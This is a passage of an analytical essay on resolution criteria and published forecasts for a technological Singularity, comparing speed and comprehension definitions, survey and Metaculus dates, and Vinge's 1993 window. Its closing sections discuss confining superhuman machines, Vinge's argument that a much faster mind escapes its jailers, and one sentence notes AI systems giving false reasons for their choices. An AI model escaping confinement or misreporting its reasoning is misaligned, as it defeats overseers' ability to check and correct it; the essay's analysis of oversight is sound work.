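A criterion has to specify something people can observe, a threshold, a deadline and a judge. One workable criterion for the speed definition is:

> The Singularity has happened if, in any year up to 2100, the World Bank's figure for inflation-adjusted world output is at least double the previous high.

The World Bank's statisticians, who already publish such figures, would be the judges. Comparing each year's output with the highest earlier level excludes recoveries from disaster. If output fell from 100 to 40 during a war and recovered to 80 a year later, it would have doubled without reaching its old peak.

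The criterion would miss some fast transitions. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would become almost fourteen times larger in a decade without ever meeting it. Correcting for inflation would also get harder in a year of extreme change, just when the correction mattered, because statisticians compare the prices of the same goods in different years and many goods would have no earlier price. And if a machine killed everyone while growth was still ordinary, as Yudkowsky expects, no doubling would be recorded.

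Forecasters who want an earlier answer can measure AI progress instead of economic growth. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. AI progress could speed up that much years before the economy doubled, or even if the economy never doubled. But forecasters would need to agree on how to measure AI progress, and the answer could depend on the scale they chose, as it does with capability scores.

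The comprehension definition needs a more elaborate test, because no statistical office counts what people fail to understand. One possibility is:

> The Singularity has happened if, by 2100, specialists have studied 100 important machine discoveries for five years and failed to explain at least half of them. The specialists must have had the full results, enough money and the chance to question the machines.

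National academies of science could act as judges and draw the 100 at random from discoveries that software or experiments had already confirmed. Marking the explanations is harder, since examiners who don't understand a discovery can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Instead, they could change one assumption of a theorem, or one part of a drug molecule, and ask the specialist whether the result would still hold. Proof software or a laboratory would then check the specialist's answer. To check that the specialist wasn't relying on instinct alone, the examiners could have the specialist teach some graduate students, then test them on new changes.

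The academies would be judging the limits of their own members, who might be reluctant to admit defeat. They would also have to decide whether people with enhanced minds may take the test. The verdict would come at least five years late, and a very persistent backlog could meet the criterion as well as a depth limit. Anyone who cares only about depth limits would want a longer period of study, which would delay the verdict further.

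A simpler method is to let a panel decide. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, comes true when more than half of a standing panel agree that AGI exists. This works even for concepts that nobody can define precisely, but forecasters must then predict what the panel will think. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics found an error caused by a question of this type. If every panelist is certain that exactly 30 per cent of the panel will one day call progress rapid, the chance of that verdict under majority rule is zero, but a careless reader would report a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress.

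### One set of beliefs, four forecasts

Suppose a forecaster uses the earlier grid of fast and slow, intelligible and unintelligible transitions to estimate what will happen by 2100. She gives 15 per cent to a fast, unintelligible transition, 10 per cent to a fast, intelligible one, and 25 per cent to a slow, unintelligible one. The remaining 50 per cent covers everything else, including no transition.

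| What a Singularity requires | Cases that count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 + 10 | 25% |
| Incomprehensibility | 15 + 25 | 40% |
| Both | 15 | 15% |
| Either | 15 + 10 + 25 | 50% |

Her forecast can range from 15 to 50 per cent depending on the definition, without any change in what she expects to happen. People who expect different things can also give the same forecast. Someone who thinks a fast transition is 40 per cent likely, and is sure that people would understand it, also says 40 per cent if he uses the speed definition. He gives no probability to the outcomes counted in her 40 per cent.

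The deadline also affects which definition gives the higher forecast. Suppose she thinks any fast transition would come before 2050, while a slow one would pass beyond human understanding only later. Her forecast for a Singularity by 2050 would then be 25 per cent under the speed definition and 15 per cent under the comprehension definition. By 2100, the figures would be 25 and 40 per cent.

New evidence also affects the two forecasts differently. If she learned that no transition could be fast, and kept the relative odds of the remaining cases the same, her speed forecast would drop to zero but her comprehension forecast would drop only from 40 to 33 per cent. If she learned instead that people can come to understand anything a machine discovers, her comprehension forecast would drop to zero and her speed forecast would drop from 25 to 17 per cent.

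### What the published forecasts measure

Most forecasts that people quote in debates about the Singularity give dates for the arrival of capable machines. Such machines might bring fast or incomprehensible change, but they might not, so these dates are at best proxies for the date of a Singularity under either definition.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports the newest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, and the Metaculus figures below are from late October 2026.

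| Forecast | Even odds by | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | 2098 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | One system passes a set of tests |
| Metaculus, first general AI | November 2030 | One system passes a harder set of tests |
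| Forecasting Research Institute, experts on AGI | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Most of the panel agree that a system on sale outperforms leading professionals in non-physical work |

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers answer so differently. The researchers asked about full automation had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date, and this may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured firms actually replacing their workers, although the definition covers only what would be feasible.

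Even the form of a question can change the answer. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half of the researchers when high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and asked the other half how likely it was to arrive within a given number of years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The combined date moved by only five years between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 2047 to 2042. But that shift is better evidence of changed opinions than the larger gaps between answers to different questions, because AI Impacts uses very similar questions each time.

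The newest answers may already be out of date, since they were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. In 2023, researchers had expected AI to need about 27 more years to solve a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI says its model solved in 2026. The 1,580 researchers who gave the newest answers also probably included too few from the leading AI companies.

Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system is three years later than its date for a weakly general one. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general-system question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives some of the requirements. A single system has to hold up in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it text, images and sound. It also has to assemble a complicated model car. A machine could therefore surpass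 every mathematician and physician and still not qualify because it couldn't assemble the car. Manifold's expected date is 2036, which differs from Metaculus's date even though the rules are the same. An expected date is an average, so a few very late guesses can pull it well past the middle estimate.

Metaculus forecasts also change in response to events. In June 2026, Metaculus users expected the weakly general system in June 2028. In October, they expected it more than nine months earlier than that.

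The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more strictly than Metaculus. Its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is still easier to achieve than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work and must be cheaper than human labour. Strictness alone therefore can't explain why the institute's experts give a later date than AI Impacts' researchers. The two groups are different, and the institute's definition requires a system to be on sale and a panel to be convinced, which takes longer than making the system feasible.

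The median date of 2050 from the institute's experts also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80 per cent chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. Superforecasters give 2047 under the same assumption. Both dates may be too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score on a hard programming test for the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

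Looser definitions bring the date much closer. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines "human-level machine intelligence" as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Volunteers in the project's 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030, twelve years before AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence. Different people made the two forecasts, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed. For them, AGI only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

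### Forecasts closer to speed and understanding

The survey by Grace and colleagues is one of a few forecasts that deal with speed more directly. The median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty. By these estimates, a Singularity probably won't follow if the definition requires a sudden start, but probably will if it requires only very fast progress at some point.

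Metaculus users expect world output to grow by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, although only 35 people had answered that question. At that rate, output would double in a little under ten years, much slower than the one-year doubling in the speed criterion. Treating the platform's date for general AI as the date of the Singularity would therefore ignore what its users expect to happen afterwards. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

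Forecasts about understanding are rarer. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, in a form that humans can understand. Only 20 per cent of 912 researchers gave this better than even odds. A system might fail this test because it gives false reasons or because researchers haven't yet learned to interpret its workings, so the answers are weak evidence about a depth limit. The researchers were somewhat more hopeful about 2043. Their median estimate was about even odds that at least some leading systems in that year could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The two questions are only loosely comparable, since one covers typical systems and the other only some, but the answers give no sign that researchers expected understanding to get steadily worse.

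The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge's favourite comparison for the Singularity was the rise of humans, so the question about level 10 is perhaps the closest existing one to what he had in mind. Experts gave level 10 an 11 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. But the scale measures only the size of a change, so a level 10 change could still be slow or easy to understand.

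### Scoring Vinge's forecast

In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed magazine version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) explains why he gave exact years. Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within the next thirty. Vinge had just predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

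These years apply only to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge treated faster progress and the end of the old rules as its consequences, and dated them only loosely. He wrote that developments people had thought might take a million years would probably happen in the next century. If someone builds a machine in 2029 that far exceeds the best humans, Vinge's forecast will have come true. But if the economy still grows at 3 per cent a year and people understand everything the machine does, there will have been no Singularity under either definition.

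The event did not happen before Vinge's window opened in 2005, unless one defines superhuman intelligence unusually generously. Vinge allowed that a person working closely with a computer might qualify, and he thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that were enough, the event would have happened by 1993, so he evidently had something more in mind.

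The late end of the window is still open. Elon Musk says that superintelligence has arrived, but only 5.9 per cent of the researchers in the October poll thought that it existed. Metaculus users expect a gap of about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, a year before the window closes. This date is rough because the range for the gap alone runs from 8 months to almost ten years.

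A forecast with a wide window can come true and still have been mediocre. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 10 per cent chance, split evenly between arrival before 2005 and arrival after 2030, and that he spread the other 90 per cent evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. If superhuman intelligence had not arrived by the end of November 2026, he would have assigned about 76 of those 90 percentage points to time that had passed without it. That would leave 14 points for the rest of the window and 5 for later years, so he would now have to put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at about 74 per cent. He might still be right, but on this reading he expected it to have happened already.

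### Forecasting the unpredictable

Forecasters can estimate when a Singularity will arrive even if it is unpredictable by definition, because the unpredictability concerns only what follows. They can study chips, budgets and research progress to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive, and decline to say what it will do. Similarly, physicists can calculate that a black hole with the mass of the Sun has its horizon about three kilometres from the centre, without knowing what is happening inside. Vinge did much the same when he gave a window for the arrival and only analogies for the aftermath.

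This separation works best when the transition is fast. In the earlier example of sixty years of machine science, machines would do much of the research long before the last human explanation failed. The date of that failure would depend partly on what the machines chose to study, which a forecaster cannot estimate if she thinks superhuman minds are unpredictable. She could date the first superhuman machine, but not the later point when a slow transition met the comprehension definition.

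Metaculus users have made forecasts for five years after AGI. They give a 1 per cent chance that humans will be extinct by then, and a 4.5 per cent chance that somebody will have copied a human mind into a computer. Their estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence implies that superintelligence would probably have existed for more than two years at that point. If the strong Event Horizon claim in Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right, and the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, these percentages are worthless.

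Scoring the forecasts later would show who was right. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always answering 50 per cent. If the best forecasters did no better than that on a large set of questions about the aftermath, prediction would have failed. However, the result would depend on the questions. If most of them were about whether machines would break the laws of physics, the future would look very predictable. The set would also leave out any development that the people writing the questions couldn't conceive of.

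A question can also stop making sense before it can be answered. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will actually be doing half of them within three years after that, and a 50 per cent chance within ten. But he calls his 75 per cent figure "irrelevant", because by then other changes would have made the idea of AI spreading through the economy obsolete. "Jobs" may no longer mean anything useful by that point, and the same could happen to "world output" and "specialists" in a resolution criterion for 2100.

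### Preparing for each kind of Singularity

For people who plan around the speed definition, the main problem is warning time. Suppose a government needs 24 months to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. If it starts when weakly general AI appears, and superintelligence follows after Metaculus's 28 months, it will finish four months early. If superintelligence follows after 8 months, at the low end of the range, the agency will open 16 months late. To be ready in that case, the government would have had to start in May 2026.

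Governments can gain time by preparing rules in advance and linking them to early signs, such as the share of AI research that machines do themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of AI research its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A rule that took effect at 50 per cent would give more notice than one triggered by economic growth. It might also give false alarms, since AI could do half the research without speeding up progress much. The same paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

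Early signs may also never appear. Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. If the transition is that sudden, rules triggered by early signs are no use, and only safeguards already in place when researchers train or test a system can help.

Planning only for speed would leave out a large part of the danger. The invented forecaster gives a slow, unintelligible transition a 25 per cent chance, the same as both kinds of fast transition combined. People would have plenty of time in that case, but they would gradually lose informed oversight, the ability to judge a machine's work by understanding the reasons for it. A medicines regulator could still run trials of a drug that no human can explain and learn that it helps most patients, but could not work out from the drug's mechanism which patients it might harm twenty years later. Regulators already approve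 some drugs without knowing how they work, but scientists may explain those drugs later, whereas nobody would ever explain a drug that lay beyond a depth limit.

Vinge's disagreement with Eric Drexler shows how the two dangers differ. Drexler proposed to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge objected on grounds of speed, using his example of the prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. He also argued against building strict rules into a machine's mind, because they would make it less capable and competitors would prefer machines without them. Even if the confinement held, Drexler's plan would need people who could understand the results well enough to judge them, and past a depth limit there would be no such people.

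Overseers would then have to rely on what they can still check. They could introduce machine discoveries in small, reversible steps and watch the effects for a long time before going further. Another machine could review the work, but people might understand the reviewer no better than the machine it was checking. Proof software avoids this problem because people understand how it works, though it only helps with questions they can state formally.

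A slow loss of understanding might also go unnoticed, because reviewers can keep approving applications after they have stopped following the reasoning. An agency could check for this by giving its reviewers a version of the comprehension criterion's test every year. The questions would be based on small changes to recent discoveries, and the correct answers would come from a laboratory or proof software. Where the reviewers failed, the agency could refuse to approve any irreversible use.
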